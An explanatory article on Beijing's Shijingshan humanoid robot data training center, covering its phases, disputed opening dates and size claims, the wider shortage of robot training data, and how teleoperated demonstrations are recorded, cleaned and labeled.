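# Beijing's Humanoid Robot Training Center in Shijingshan

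## What opened in Beijing, and when

At the Humanoid Robot Data Training Center in Shijingshan, a district in western Beijing, people guide robots through ordinary tasks while sensors record the movements. Robot companies use the recordings to train the software that will later control the robots without a person's help. A humanoid robot is built roughly like a person, with a torso, a head, two arms and usually two legs, though some have a wheeled base instead. The largest part of the center is a joint project of the Shijingshan district government and Leju Robotics, a Shenzhen robot maker founded in 2016. In *Do Androids Dream of Domestic Feats?*, a China Daily report, Hou (2026) counted nearly 200 trainers and 100 robots there.

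The robots practice in full-size copies of factories, shops and homes. The Shijingshan District government's *Over 10,000 Square Meters* (2025), the official announcement of the opening, lists 16 of these settings in four groups: factory work, the smart home, care for the elderly and uses of 5G mobile networks. The robots do mundane tasks such as taking medicine bottles from a cabinet, sorting parcels on a conveyor belt, carrying goods through a mock factory, leafing through office files, cleaning tables and sorting garbage. The center uses Leju's own Kuavo model, which is 1.66 meters tall. *China opens robotics school for humanoid training* (Aliyeva, 2025) describes a two-story building with separate training "cells" that the staff can rearrange for new tasks. *Showcase + Scale* (2026), an article in the weekly Beijing Review, describes practice that is closer to showmanship, with robots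 doing slow tai chi and writing a Chinese character with brush and ink.

In teleoperation, a trainer wears a headset and holds a pair of controllers, and the robot copies the trainer's movements in real time. While the trainer steers the robot through a task, such as lifting fruit off a table and into a box, instruments on the robot record camera images, the angle of each joint and the force of the grip. Each recorded run is called a demonstration. Zhu Kai, the center's general manager, says in The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*, from August 2026, that even one basic skill requires thousands of sets of data. Engineers use these data to train a policy, a learned program that takes in what the robot senses at one moment and outputs its next movement. With a good enough policy, the robot can do the task without a trainer controlling it.

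Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. Chinese sources usually call it "embodied intelligence," and they often divide a humanoid robot into a "brain," which perceives and decides, a "cerebellum," which coordinates movement, and the body itself. In Hou's example of fetching a glass of water, the brain has to decide what counts as a cup, where to grasp it and how much water is enough, and the cerebellum then turns those decisions into signals for dozens of joints. The backflips that Chinese humanoids performed on television at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala demonstrated the cerebellum, and engineers had programmed them in advance. The Shijingshan center exists mainly to develop the brain. China has dozens of such facilities, where robots or people repeat tasks to produce training data. The industry calls them training grounds, according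 to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026).

### The opening date

Accounts of the opening differ by as much as nine months, partly because the center opened in phases. Phase one was ready by mid-April 2025 and occupied about 3,000 square meters in Shougang Park, the grounds of a former steelworks. According to the Shijingshan District government's *3,000㎡! Beijing's First Humanoid Robot Data Training Center Inaugurated in Shijingshan* (2025), the district supplies the premises, funding and help with finding uses for the robots, while Ruiqing (Beijing) Robotics supplies equipment and staff. Phase two, which has a different industrial partner, is the site with the 200 trainers and the Kuavo robots that later drew reporters from abroad.

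Phase two was completed in September 2025, according to a July 2026 Global Times report that the Russian outlet Sputnik reposted as *Inside Beijing's Shijingshan Robot Training Center, a New Service Sector Takes Off* (2026). It was open by October 1, 2025, when *China opens largest humanoid training center preparing robots for real world* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, said the center had "recently opened" with about 100 robots. The district government also said "recently opened" on October 9, and on October 10 China Daily's *China's humanoid robots speed into reality* (2025) described the facility as newly inaugurated. None of these three October sources gives the exact opening day.

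Some accounts put the opening in January 2026. I know of no report from that month of an opening in Shijingshan, and the October coverage rules out that date for phase two. My best guess is that these accounts repeated older news.

Aliyeva's article, published in Azerbaijan on December 24, 2025, presents phase two as a newly opened school. Humanoid Guide's *China Expands Robot Schools for Humanoid Training and Data Drive*, published after the January 2026 CES trade show, retells a Korean report via an American website. It repeats the district's October figures for a Leju center (10,000 square meters, more than 20 skills, about six million pieces of data a year) but places the center in Hebei, the province that surrounds Beijing. Readers who first saw the story in that article would have thought it was new.

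Two other facilities did open that January, which may have added to the confusion. A 6,000-square-meter training ground in Zigong, Sichuan province, opened on January 8, according to the trade publication All About Industries. On January 29, the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics launched a platform for making robots in Beijing's E-Town development zone. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes it as a set of production lines on five floors. The ground floor stores parts, and each robot needs more than 1,000 of them. On the third floor, engineers attach torsos and limbs and test each part for one to three hours. Every finished robot must then pass a two-hour endurance run. The launch coincided with the completion of the thousandth robot, and Guo's *Beijing center opens platform for scaling up humanoid robots* (2026)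 notes that the platform had already been running since 2025.

The same E-Town organization does have its own training ground, separate from both the production lines and the Shijingshan center. Shijingshan also has two facilities nicknamed "robot kindergarten." Wang, Zhan and Zhao used the name for the Leju site in China Youth Daily, and Financial News' *Beijing Opens a "Robot Kindergarten"* (2026) reports that another opened in the district on September 1, 2026. Tashan Technology, which makes touch sensors, founded the second one with the research team of Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and reward. The robots there are supposed to learn on their own.

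### How large it is

The district government called the center China's largest. By November 2025, *Discover the job of a robot 'coach'*, a summary of a CGTN video on the technology site Notebookcheck, had called it both China's largest and the world's largest. The article gives no figures for any site outside China. China's market share suggests that the "world's largest" claim could be true. Xinhua puts that share at roughly 80% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in 2025, and the country with most of the industry is likely to have the largest training center.

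The Chinese claim has become narrower, though not in every publication. *Beijing's Shijingshan district kicks off the third phase* (Guo and Wang, 2026) cites local officials as saying that the center is the country's largest. By July 2026, the Global Times was calling it "one of China's largest" facilities for full-size humanoids. In August, Beijing Review called it the largest center for full-size bipedal (two-legged) humanoids, while The Standard kept the earlier wording.

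Shanghai's training ground for robots of many makes, which opened in January 2025, was called the largest of its kind in China before Beijing's was. Global Times' *Shanghai rolls out the country's first heterogeneous humanoid robot training ground* (2025) based that description on its room for more than 100 robots. eWeek's *Inside China's Push to Build a Shared 'Super Brain' for Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives an area of 5,000 square meters for what appears to be the same site. The other serious rivals are in Zhengzhou, described in Shi and Qi's *Henan facility trains robots to excel in different scenarios* (2026), and in Hangzhou, described in Xinhua's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026). The figures for the E-Town training ground come from Xinhua's *A glimpse of embodied intelligence robot data and training base in Beijing* (2026), and those for a smaller Leju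 center in Jinan come from the Jinan government's *Training center in Jinan fuels evolution of humanoid robots* (2026).

| Training ground | Floor area (square meters) | Robots | Settings | Source and date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shijingshan, phase two | 10,000 | about 100 | 16 | Shijingshan District government and CGTN, October 2025 |
| Shanghai | 5,000 | more than 100 | – | eWeek, June 2026 |
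| Zhengzhou | – | 140 | 27 | Shi and Qi, March 2026 |
| Hangzhou | – | more than 140 | over 40 | Xinhua, August 2026 |
| Beijing E-Town | – | more than 120 models | over 30 | Xinhua, June 2026 |
| Zigong | 6,000 | – | – | All About Industries, 2026 |
| Jinan | 4,000 | 45 | 11 | Jinan government, March 2026 |

Shijingshan compares best on floor area. Phase two has twice the space of the Shanghai site and well over that of Zigong. This lead is uncertain, though. The reports on Zhengzhou and Hangzhou give numbers of robots and settings but not floor area. Wang and colleagues give only 6,000 square meters for the Beijing center, the same as Zigong, while nearly every other source repeats the official 10,000, and none explains the difference. Jinan could also overtake Beijing. China Daily's *Jinan's first humanoid robot training center begins operation* (2025) gives that center a total of 21,000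 square meters, including 5,200 in the first phase.

The claim is wrong by number of robots, at least for phase two alone. Zhengzhou and Hangzhou each have about 40 more, and Shanghai has as many in half the space. The Shijingshan center as a whole might have more than any of them. The district government reported over 100 robots in phase one, CGTN about 100 in phase two, and Guo and Wang more than 100, of different makes, at the launch of phase three. If those are three separate fleets, the total is over 300. But none of these reports gives a total, and the last figure may include robots from the earlier phases.

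The output figures are no clearer. Hou reports that the Shijingshan center can produce more than 8 million data records a year. Shi and Qi report up to 50,000 entries a day in Zhengzhou, with nearly 70 data collectors compared with Beijing's 200. At that rate, Zhengzhou would reach 8 million entries in 160 days. The two centers may well be counting different things, since a single record in Beijing can last from seconds to minutes.

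The August 2026 wording, about full-size two-legged robots, is probably the safest version of the claim. Shanghai and Zhengzhou mix many robot designs, and some of Hangzhou's humanoids roll on wheels. But the published counts for those cities do not list walking robots separately, so even this version rests more on the center's reputation than on a comparison.

### The five phases

Zhu Kai set out the plan for the whole center in the Global Times report of July 2026. With the dates from the other reports, it runs as follows:

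- Phase one, April 2025: basic handling data from desktop robots, in Shougang Park. (The district's own announcement called these robots humanoids.) It reopened in September 2026 after an upgrade, under a new name and with just over 1,500 square meters, according to Beijing Daily's *北京首个人形机器人数据训练中心升级亮相* (2026).
- Phase two, September 2025: full-size two-legged humanoids in complex settings, with Leju Robotics.
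- Phase three, March 27, 2026: data on touch, combined with data from other senses, with Tashan Technology.
- Phases four and five, still to come in July 2026 and without a date in Zhu's account: support for training embodied AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models from which developers make more specialized ones.

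## The shortage of robot data and the first training grounds, to August 2025

Developers of language models could start with books, articles and web pages that people had already written, but no similar store of robot movements existed. A video of someone folding a towel does not include the angles of their joints or the pressure of their fingers. It also lacks the motor commands that a robot's policy has to learn to produce.

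Robot companies therefore had to make the data themselves. According to *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), this takes real robots in a controlled environment, equipment that logs every joint, and people to supervise the work. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) found that even the largest collections of robot data were a fraction of the size of standard datasets for vision and language. Most also covered only one room, one set of objects or a few tasks.

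### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the size of the shortage in an August 2025 editorial for the journal Science Robotics, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025). A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model, while the largest reported robot dataset, with video and motor positions recorded together, ran for about one year. Many robots working in parallel had needed a little under a year to record that dataset. At the same rate, collecting as much robot training data as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

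Goldberg does not show the conversion from text to reading time, but it is easy to check. 100,000 years is about 53 billion minutes. At 250 words a minute, without stopping to sleep, a person would read about 13 trillion words in that time, roughly the amount of text developers were using to train a large language model in 2024.

The ratio is more reliable than the waiting time, which assumes that the world keeps recording one year of data per year. If output doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the 17th year. The waiting time also assumes that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and nobody knows whether it does. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots to come eventually, and thinks the quickest way to get the data is to put conventionally engineered robots to work and record them on the job.

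Goldberg considers two cheaper sources of data, online video and simulation, unreliable for teaching robots to handle objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, including many clips of people cooking, stacking cups or folding laundry, but software can only roughly reconstruct the 3D positions of fingers and objects from flat images. Simulation works well for teaching robots to fly, walk and even do backflips, but it works badly for grasping, which depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of whatever the robot is holding. An error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

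Jiang Lei, chief scientist of a state-backed robotics center in Shanghai, made the same distinction between moving and handling objects. In China Daily's *Shanghai robotics innovation center signs training agreements with tech companies* (2025), he says humanoids had basically mastered walking, running and jumping over the past 20 years, and that getting them to work would be the task of the next ten. For that, companies needed teleoperation, which Goldberg compares to puppetry because a person has to choose every motion, again and again.

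### Three shared datasets

Researchers first tried to pool the data they already had. Open X-Embodiment, published in October 2023 by a collaboration of 21 institutions, converted 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into one format. The pool held more than a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, ranging from single arms to four-legged machines. This was cross-embodiment data, meaning data from one kind of robot that can help train another. O'Neill and colleagues found that models trained on the pool could outperform models trained only on data from the setting in which they were tested.

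The common format reduced each action to seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper was open. But the team did not align the laboratories' coordinate systems, and a number could stand for a position on one robot and a speed on another, so the same seven numbers could produce very different movements on two robots. Most of the skills were also versions of picking something up and putting it down.

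The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, which runs the E-Town production lines, tried the opposite approach with Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their dataset, RoboMIND, came out in December 2024 and has since had a successor. Wu and colleagues recorded all 107,000 demonstrations of 479 tasks themselves, to one standard, on four kinds of robot. (AgiBot's comparison table, discussed below, gives 55,000, probably from an earlier version.) About 30,000 of the demonstrations come from simulation, and only about 15,000 from a humanoid, the center's own Tien Kung. The team also published 5,000 failed attempts with their causes, so that models could learn from them.

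AgiBot, a Shanghai robot company, then applied a single standard to a much larger dataset. It released the first part of the dataset, AgiBot World, on December 30, 2024, and the full set followed in March 2025. The accompanying paper, *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025), lists 1,001,552 demonstrations of 217 tasks, all from one model of wheeled, two-armed robot. The figure for the length of Open X-Embodiment in the table below comes from the AgiBot World project's website, OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025).

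| Dataset | Published | Demonstrations | Hours | Robots | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | October 2023 | more than 1 million | about 2,000 | 22 kinds | 160,266 |
| RoboMIND, first version | December 2024 | 107,000 | 305.5 | 4 kinds | 479 |
| AgiBot World | March 2025 | 1,001,552 | 2,976.4 | about 100 of one kind | 217 |

The task counts are not comparable, because Open X-Embodiment probably counts almost every differently worded instruction as a separate task. The recordings in all three datasets have a combined length of about seven months.

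AgiBot overstated its lead in its publicity. TMTPost's *Agibot Launches AgiBot World, 10 Times Larger Than Google's Dataset* (2024) repeats the company's claims that AgiBot World has ten times as much data on long tasks as Open X-Embodiment, in which Google took part, and a hundred times as many scenarios. The first claim may well be true, but the headline leaves out "long tasks." In total, AgiBot World has about one and a half times as many hours of data as Open X-Embodiment and no more demonstrations. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the AgiBot team's own paper, which lists 106 scenes for AgiBot World and 311 for Open X-Embodiment.

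The paper gives the typical length of a demonstration as about 30 seconds, but 2,976.4 hours divided by 1,001,552 demonstrations is less than 11 seconds each. Perhaps the team counted each step of a long task as a separate demonstration. Either way, a million demonstrations can amount to quite different quantities of data, depending on their length.

The case for AgiBot World's quality is stronger. The team trained one copy of an existing robot model, RDT, on AgiBot World and another on Open X-Embodiment. In familiar settings, the AgiBot World copy had an average task-completion score of 0.77, against 0.47 for the other. In changed settings, the scores were 0.67 and 0.38. Even a copy trained on an early 236-hour portion of AgiBot World outscored the one trained on Open X-Embodiment's roughly 2,000 hours. The gap is large, though the test probably favored AgiBot World because most of the Open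 X-Embodiment data came from quite different machines.

Controlling the whole process also let AgiBot fix problems at the source, which could not have been done with 60 datasets from 34 laboratories. The team trained trial policies on small batches of recordings and watched how the robots behaved. When the robots kept pausing before they moved, the team changed its instructions to the operators and cut the idle frames from the recordings. The people who checked the recordings had already complained that they contained too much idle time.

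### AgiBot's data factory

AgiBot recorded the data in a purpose-built facility in Shanghai's Pudong district, one of the earliest training grounds in China. KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways* gives its area as 3,000 square meters, with another 1,000 planned. The AgiBot paper gives 4,000, which presumably includes the extension. Builders finished the site in just over a month. Nearly 100 robots practiced there, each with its own instructor, in copies of homes, shops, restaurants, factories and offices. One robot at a mock supermarket checkout held a barcode scanner in one hand and balanced the goods in the other. According to Yicai's *China's Agibot to Make Robot Dataset Open Source*, homes account for 40% of the scenarios in the dataset and factories for 20%.

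Yao Maoqing, who ran the facility, told KrASIA that AgiBot built it to collect data for a large model for robots, which the company decided to develop in June 2024. AgiBot first tried public datasets, but they were too inconsistent. For example, data from an arm with six joints did not suit an arm with seven. The company then trained robots on a few thousand of its own recordings. The robots learned some actions but failed when the lighting changed or an object had a different color. Yao concluded that AgiBot needed far more data, eventually tens of millions of data points and perhaps billions.

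KrASIA reports more than a million data points from the first two months. If these are the million demonstrations in AgiBot World, each robot contributed about 30 hours of finished recordings, less than one working week. The rest of the time presumably went to preparing scenes, failed attempts and waiting. At that pace, a site with 100 robots would add about two years of data per calendar year, and fifty such sites would need about 1,000 years to close Goldberg's gap.

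This calculation is rough, and the pace could improve a lot, but it suggests that copying AgiBot's factory many times over would not be enough if robots need as much data as language models. AgiBot has since started recording outside its replicas, and it describes its 2026 dataset as covering a wide range of real-world environments.

### A public training ground in Shanghai

AgiBot built its factory for one kind of robot, but the National and Local Co-Built Humanoid Robotics Innovation Center, where Jiang Lei is chief scientist, wanted a training ground for robots from all developers. When the center was founded in June 2024, it planned to start with room for 100 robots and to train 1,000 at once by 2027, according to Jin's *China Sets Up Humanoid Robot Innovation Hub* (2024). The training ground opened in Shanghai's Zhangjiang area on January 21, 2025. More than ten companies and research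 institutes signed agreements with it at the ceremony, and Yicai's *China's First Humanoid Robot Training Base Opens in Shanghai* names AgiBot among them.

The center was still testing and adjusting its equipment in April, and its managers expected full operation in July, according to Global Times' *China's first heterogenous humanoid robot training facility set to put into use* (2025). The article reports more than 100 types of robot. *揭秘人形机器人“学校”* (2025), which the Fujian newspaper Haixia Dushi Bao compiled from other outlets' reports, instead gives more than 100 machines from at least ten companies, which is much more likely.

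Xu Bin, the center's general manager, saw the variety of robots as the point of the project. Robots from different makers have different numbers of joints and different motors, so data from one often do not work for another, and each company ends up recording the same movements again. The center wanted to build a shared store of data instead.

The store was to begin with about 45 atomic skills, short actions such as grasping, picking, placing and carrying. A longer job is a sequence of these actions. Restocking a shelf, for example, might involve grasping a bottle, carrying it and placing it. A robot that already has the skills should only have to work out the order, and the developer of a new model should not have to start from nothing. Yang Zhengye, the center's marketing director, described the final step as the robot breaking an instruction into parts and carrying them out using what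 it sees.

Even an atomic skill takes many repetitions, because a small change in an object's size, shape or angle calls for a different movement. One trainer might repeat an action up to 600 times a day. Yang told reporters that a robot only begins to "think" after about 50,000 repetitions of an action. At 600 a day, that would take one person about 83 days.

The center produced 20,000 to 30,000 data entries a day in April 2025. It aimed for 50,000 a day from July and more than 10 million entries by the end of the year. The year-end target was ambitious but possible, since half a year at 50,000 a day would produce about 9 million.

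### Phase one in Shougang Park

Shijingshan had been planning something similar since 2024. The district government's draft development plan for the humanoid industry, *石景山区人形机器人产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）*, called for a data platform that would collect movements through motion capture and teleoperation and make more of the data open. The district also already had a supplier, RealMan Robotics, which makes very light robot arms. The district government's *Shijingshan District to Establish Humanoid Robotics Industry Base* (2025) lists RealMan among successful local companies.

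RealMan became the main technology and equipment provider for phase one of the Shijingshan center and helped run it day to day, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *RealMan Launches a Pioneering Humanoid Robotics Data Training Center in Beijing*. It is unclear how RealMan and Ruiqing, the district's partner, divided the work.

The site in Shougang Park had two parts. Most of the basic teaching took place in the training zone, a classroom of more than 700 square meters with over 100 tables. Haixia Dushi Bao reported 80 robots standing at the tables in early April 2025, with bottles, tissues and soft toys in front of them. The exercises included folding towels, turning screws, picking fruit and pressing buttons.

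In the application zone, robots practiced more specialized work in ten mock settings, including an electronics factory, a car assembly line, a shop and a home for elderly care. They made coffee and wiped washbasins. According to the Shijingshan District government, they also arranged bed sheets and, on a balcony, watered plants and harvested tomatoes.

Training the robots was slow. For the first three days, they spent eight hours a day mainly learning to pick up bottles. A reporter watched one trainer use a hand-held control arm to make a robot place one bottle on top of another. The trainer made almost ten attempts in ten minutes, and the bottle fell twice. Eventually the robot stacked three bottles, with the first two balanced cap to cap. Zhang Qinfeng, who ran the center, said that a new trainer could learn the basic controls in an hour but that teaching a robot a skill took at least a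 week.

#### Humanoids or wheeled arms?

The district announced more than 100 humanoid robots for phase one. But a district official, Fu Hang, later described the same fleet as 100 wheeled robotic arms in BCCCI's *Advanced humanoid robot training marches ahead*, a reposted China Daily report from March 2026.

RealMan's description explains most of the difference. Manufacturing Business Technology reports 108 robots of several designs, including two-armed robots with adjustable height, humanoids on wheels, four-legged robots and drones with arms. Someone who expects a humanoid to have legs would call a two-armed robot on a wheeled base a pair of arms on wheels. So both sources probably describe the same hundred or so machines, and Fu's wording gives the better picture. The district's count was also slightly too high, because a drone with an arm is not a humanoid.

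The fleet was about as large as Shanghai's, but RealMan expected it to produce only a little over a million data points a year, about a tenth of Shanghai's target for 2025. The two sites may have counted data points differently. Staffing was probably also a factor. Phase one opened with just over 30 trainers, and a trainer guides one robot at a time, so most of the 80 robots in the classroom must have stood idle.

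RealMan showed the site to the industry at an open day on August 15, 2025. None of the robots it listed walked on two legs. A month later, Leju's Kuavo robots became the first full-size humanoids recorded in the district that did.

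## Phase two: how a movement is recorded

The 16 settings in the phase two hall include car assembly, shops, and a home with a living room, kitchen and bathroom, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. In the factory settings, robots return empty boxes to storage, sort rolls of material, and weigh and pack products. In the home settings, they cook and tidy the bedroom.

The district government sorts these settings into four groups, but the July 2026 Global Times report on Sputnik lists three: industrial production, commercial services and household services. The center chooses its settings based on what companies need, so it may have rearranged some between the two reports.

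The reports on the center do not explain "5G integration", one of the four groups. *Data collector trains humanoid robots with VR in Qingdao, Shandong* (2026) describes a training ground that plans to use 5G-A, an upgraded 5G network, to keep trainers and robots synchronized to within milliseconds. In Beijing, too, the term may mean controlling robots over a mobile network.

Leju publishes a dataset recorded with the Kuavo 4 Pro, which is described in the dataset's documentation, Leju Robotics' *LET*. The robot is 1.66 meters tall, weighs 55 kilograms and walks at up to 7 kilometers an hour. It has 40 movable joints: 12 in the legs, 14 in the arms, 2 in the neck and 12 in the hands. Some Kuavos have simple grippers instead of hands, and some roll on wheels. The sample label in the documentation comes from a site in the Yangtze Delta, not Beijing, but the robot's height and camera positions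 match descriptions of the Beijing center, so recordings there probably look much the same.

### From the trainer's hand to the robot's

When the Global Times visited, a 22-year-old trainer named Zhao Ran was teaching a robot to clear a table. Zhao moved two controllers, and software turned their movements into movements of the robot's arms. The robot opened its gripper, picked up a piece of fruit and put it in a box.

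The best measurements of this process come from a different project, *Humanoid Everyday* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), which recorded about 10,300 demonstrations of 260 tasks on two models of humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The operators saw through the robot's cameras and wore an Apple Vision Pro headset, whose cameras tracked their wrists and fingers.

The software then has to convert the trainer's pose into a pose for a robot with different proportions, a step engineers call retargeting. Copying the trainer's joint angles would not work. Suppose the trainer's upper arm and forearm are each 32 centimeters long, and the robot's are each 30. To reach an apple 42 centimeters from the shoulder, the trainer bends the elbow to an angle of 82 degrees. At the same angle, the robot's hand would stop 2.6 centimeters short of the apple.

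For the arms, therefore, the software starts from where the hand should be and works back to the joint angles. This calculation is inverse kinematics. For a simplified arm that moves in one plane, the law of cosines gives the angle θ of the elbow:

cos θ = (a² + b² − d²) / 2ab

Here a and b are the lengths of the upper arm and forearm, and d is the distance from the shoulder to the hand. With a and b at 30 centimeters and d at 42, θ is about 89 degrees, so the robot has to straighten its elbow a little more than the trainer does.

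A real arm is more complicated. Six numbers describe where a hand is and which way it points, but each of Kuavo's arms has seven joints, so infinitely many sets of joint angles can usually put the hand in the same position. A person can similarly lay a hand flat on a table and swing the elbow up and down without moving the hand. The software has to choose one set of angles many times a second, normally one close to the arm's current position so that the elbow does not jump.

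Fingers need their own retargeting method because a robot may not have the same number as the trainer. The smaller of the two robots in Humanoid Everyday has only three on each hand. The software typically looks for joint angles that put the robot's fingertips in roughly the same arrangement as the trainer's. Kuavo's five-fingered hand takes six numbers, two of them for the thumb. A gripper like the one in the fruit exercise takes only one, from 0 (open) to 100 (closed).

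#### Half a second of delay

All of this has to happen quickly. Zhao and colleagues measured a 500-millisecond delay in Unitree's official software between the operator's movement and the command to the robot. If the operator's hand moves at 20 centimeters a second, the robot is 10 centimeters behind. An operator can cope with that only by moving slowly or by stopping to let the robot catch up.

The team cut the delay to 2 milliseconds, which is less than half a millimeter of movement at the same speed. The official program ran its tasks one after another, so the arm had to wait while the computer read the sensors and saved the images. The new version runs these tasks in parallel, with inverse kinematics in its own process, and the programs exchange results through shared memory. This also halved the time needed to collect data on an ordinary laptop.

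The 2 milliseconds can only be the software's share of the delay. The robot's motors need time to move the arm, and the cameras take a new picture only every 33 milliseconds, so the operator sees the result later than that. Still, changing only the software doubled the output of the same robot and operator, at a much lower cost than adding a second robot.

#### Suits, gloves and mechanical arms

Besides headsets and controllers, the Beijing center uses motion capture, in which sensors follow the trainer's body. Xinhua's *Humanoid robots get trained at "Robot School" in Beijing* (2026) shows a version that combines cameras with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. This version comes from Noitom, a company in another district of the city.

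Zhu Kai also lists exoskeletons, mechanical frames that measure the trainer's movements directly. Leju Robotics' *LET* (2025), the documentation for a second dataset with touch data, describes one with 14 joints, as many as Kuavo's two arms have. If the joints correspond one to one, the software can pass each angle straight to the robot and skip the inverse kinematics. For the hands, Leju uses gloves that track the fingers. One of them pushes back when the robot grips something, whereas a trainer with ordinary controllers has to judge the grip by eye.

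### What the robot records

While Zhao's robot moves the fruit, three cameras film the movement, one on the robot's head and one on each hand. The hand cameras matter because the robot's arm often blocks the view from the head just as the gripper closes. In Leju's dataset, each camera stores a color image and a depth image, which gives the distance to every point in view. Sensors in the legs, arms and neck log the position, speed and acceleration of 28 joints and the electric current in their motors. Other sensors track how the body tilts and turns.

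The recording stores both the position that the software ordered for each joint and the position that the joint actually reached. When a gripper closes on an apple, for example, the order may be 100, fully closed, but the fingers stop at 60 because the apple is in the way. A policy trained only on the actual positions would learn to close the gripper to 60 and might hold the apple too loosely to lift it. The current in the gripper's motor also gives a rough idea of how hard the gripper is squeezing, though Leju has added touch sensors to some of its hands.

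The cameras and sensors also have to share one clock. They record at different rates, so the system time-stamps every image and measurement and lines them up later. If the images lagged 100 milliseconds behind the joint data, a hand moving at 20 centimeters a second would appear two centimeters from its true position, and a policy would learn to close the gripper too early or too late. *在“数据荒漠”上修路* (2026), a post in the Chinese newsletter Datayuan about recording methods that Leju introduced in April 2026, reports that the company keeps the error below 10 milliseconds. At the same speed, the hand would appear less than two millimeters out of place. Zhao and colleagues report an error of less than one millisecond.

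### Cleaning and labeling

The center's staff clean and label each recording before it can be used for training. Cleaning means removing recordings, or parts of them, that would teach the wrong thing, such as the long pauses AgiBot found in its early data.

Labels describe what happens and when. In Leju Robotics' format, each recording has a description of the starting scene, such as colored coils in the middle of a table with boxes on either side. It also has a list of steps, each with a start time, an end time, the name of an atomic skill ("pick") and a short sentence ("pick coil from table"). The sentence lets a model connect the movement with an instruction that a person might give. The recordings in the dataset cover 117 atomic skills. The Shijingshan District government's figure of just over 20 counts the skills that the robots in Beijing have mastered.

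Labeling is a lot of work. BitRobot's *HIW500* (2026), an open dataset of humanoids recorded outside the laboratory, has more than 148,000 labeled steps in just over 500 hours, or one about every 12 seconds. At that rate, the Beijing center would need about 18 million labels for the recordings it projects it will make in a year.

Leju's main dataset has 20 folders of labeled recordings from real robots and 30 of unlabeled ones, including both table-clearing tasks. The sample label in the documentation contains a mistake. Its start and end times are 0.174 seconds apart, but its stated duration is 0.233 seconds, and either would be extremely fast for picking up a coil. The sample may be only an illustration. Leju says that experts label the data and people check the result, so errors like this should be rare in the data itself.

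### Different lighting and dropped cups

A thousand recordings of the same apple in the same spot would be of little use, because a policy could match them all by repeating one fixed movement, without using the camera images. When the trainer moves the apple between recordings, a policy has to use the images to match them.

This problem occurs in practice. When Zhao and colleagues trained seven kinds of policy on Humanoid Everyday, with 40 demonstrations of each task, one called ACT tended to replay the recorded movements without adjusting to changes in the scene. A much larger model had the same tendency.

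Trainers in Beijing therefore vary the scene. Hou describes them changing the lighting, putting obstacles in front of a cup and swapping the cup's contents. New lighting affects the colors and shadows in the image but not the correct movement, so the policy has to learn to ignore it. An obstacle requires a different movement because the arm has to go around it. A full cup may look the same as an empty one from the side, but it is heavier and has to stay upright.

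Every new arrangement takes time to set up, and variety does not solve every problem. The best of the seven policies succeeded in 51% of its attempts across seven test tasks. The hardest task was putting a rose into a vase, with one success in 70 attempts across all seven policies. Many of the policies could lift the rose but then failed to get its thin stem into the opening.

The center also keeps recordings in which the robot's hand slips and the cup falls. Wang Qiang, who runs the technical side of Leju's training center, told Hou that robots have to learn what is wrong as well as what is correct. Someone has to mark the failures, because a policy that imitated every recording equally would also learn to drop cups. If the labels give the cause of each failure, as RoboMIND's do, engineers can train software to notice when a grasp is going wrong. If the trainer picks the cup up again, the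 second half of the recording is a good demonstration of how to recover.

### How much the center records

In October 2025, China Daily reported a projected 5,000 hours of data a month, and the Shijingshan District government gave a total of more than 6 million data points a year. If each data point is one record, 60,000 hours a year works out to an average of about 36 seconds per record, which agrees with Hou's description of records that last from seconds to minutes. A data point cannot be a single camera frame. Humanoid Everyday has 3 million frames in only about 28 hours, so 6 million frames would take less than 60 hours to record.

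With 100 robots, the projection works out to 50 hours per robot per month, or 2.4 hours per working day. That is believable, because the rest of a shift would go to putting the fruit back on the table, changing the scene, swapping trainers and fixing robots.

Leju's other sites have similar ratios of data to robots. In Cixi, Zhejiang province, 40 robots can produce more than 30,000 hours a year, according to Xinhua's *In pics* (2026), or about 62 hours per robot per month. China Daily's *Humanoid robot training ground launched in Ningbo* (2026) names Leju as the operator. China Daily also reported that the Jinan site was expected to produce 3 million data points a year. The Jinan government counted 45 robots there, which works out to about 67,000 data points per robot, compared with 60,000 in Beijing.

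The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are all capacities or forecasts. Leju may be multiplying the number of robots by a standard rate.

If the Beijing center reaches 60,000 hours a year, it will record nearly seven years of data per calendar year, more than three times the early pace of AgiBot's factory, which had about the same number of robots. Fifty centers like it would still need almost 300 years to close Goldberg's 100,000-year gap.

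#### Records, interactions and exercises

Later claims are higher and harder to reconcile. The table assumes 100 robots and 250 working days a year.

| Claim | Source and date | Per robot per working day |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 hours a month | China Daily, October 2025 | 2.4 hours |
| 6 million data points a year | Shijingshan District government, October 2025 | 240 |
| 8 million records a year | Hou, March 2026 | 320 |
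| 1,000 interactions per robot per day | Beijing Review, August 2026 | 1,000 |

The rise from 6 million to 8 million could be real. The center was still hiring trainers in March 2026, and 320 records of 36 seconds take only 3.2 hours a day. That rate would also put Beijing close to Zhengzhou, where Shi and Qi's figures come to as many as 357 entries per robot per day.

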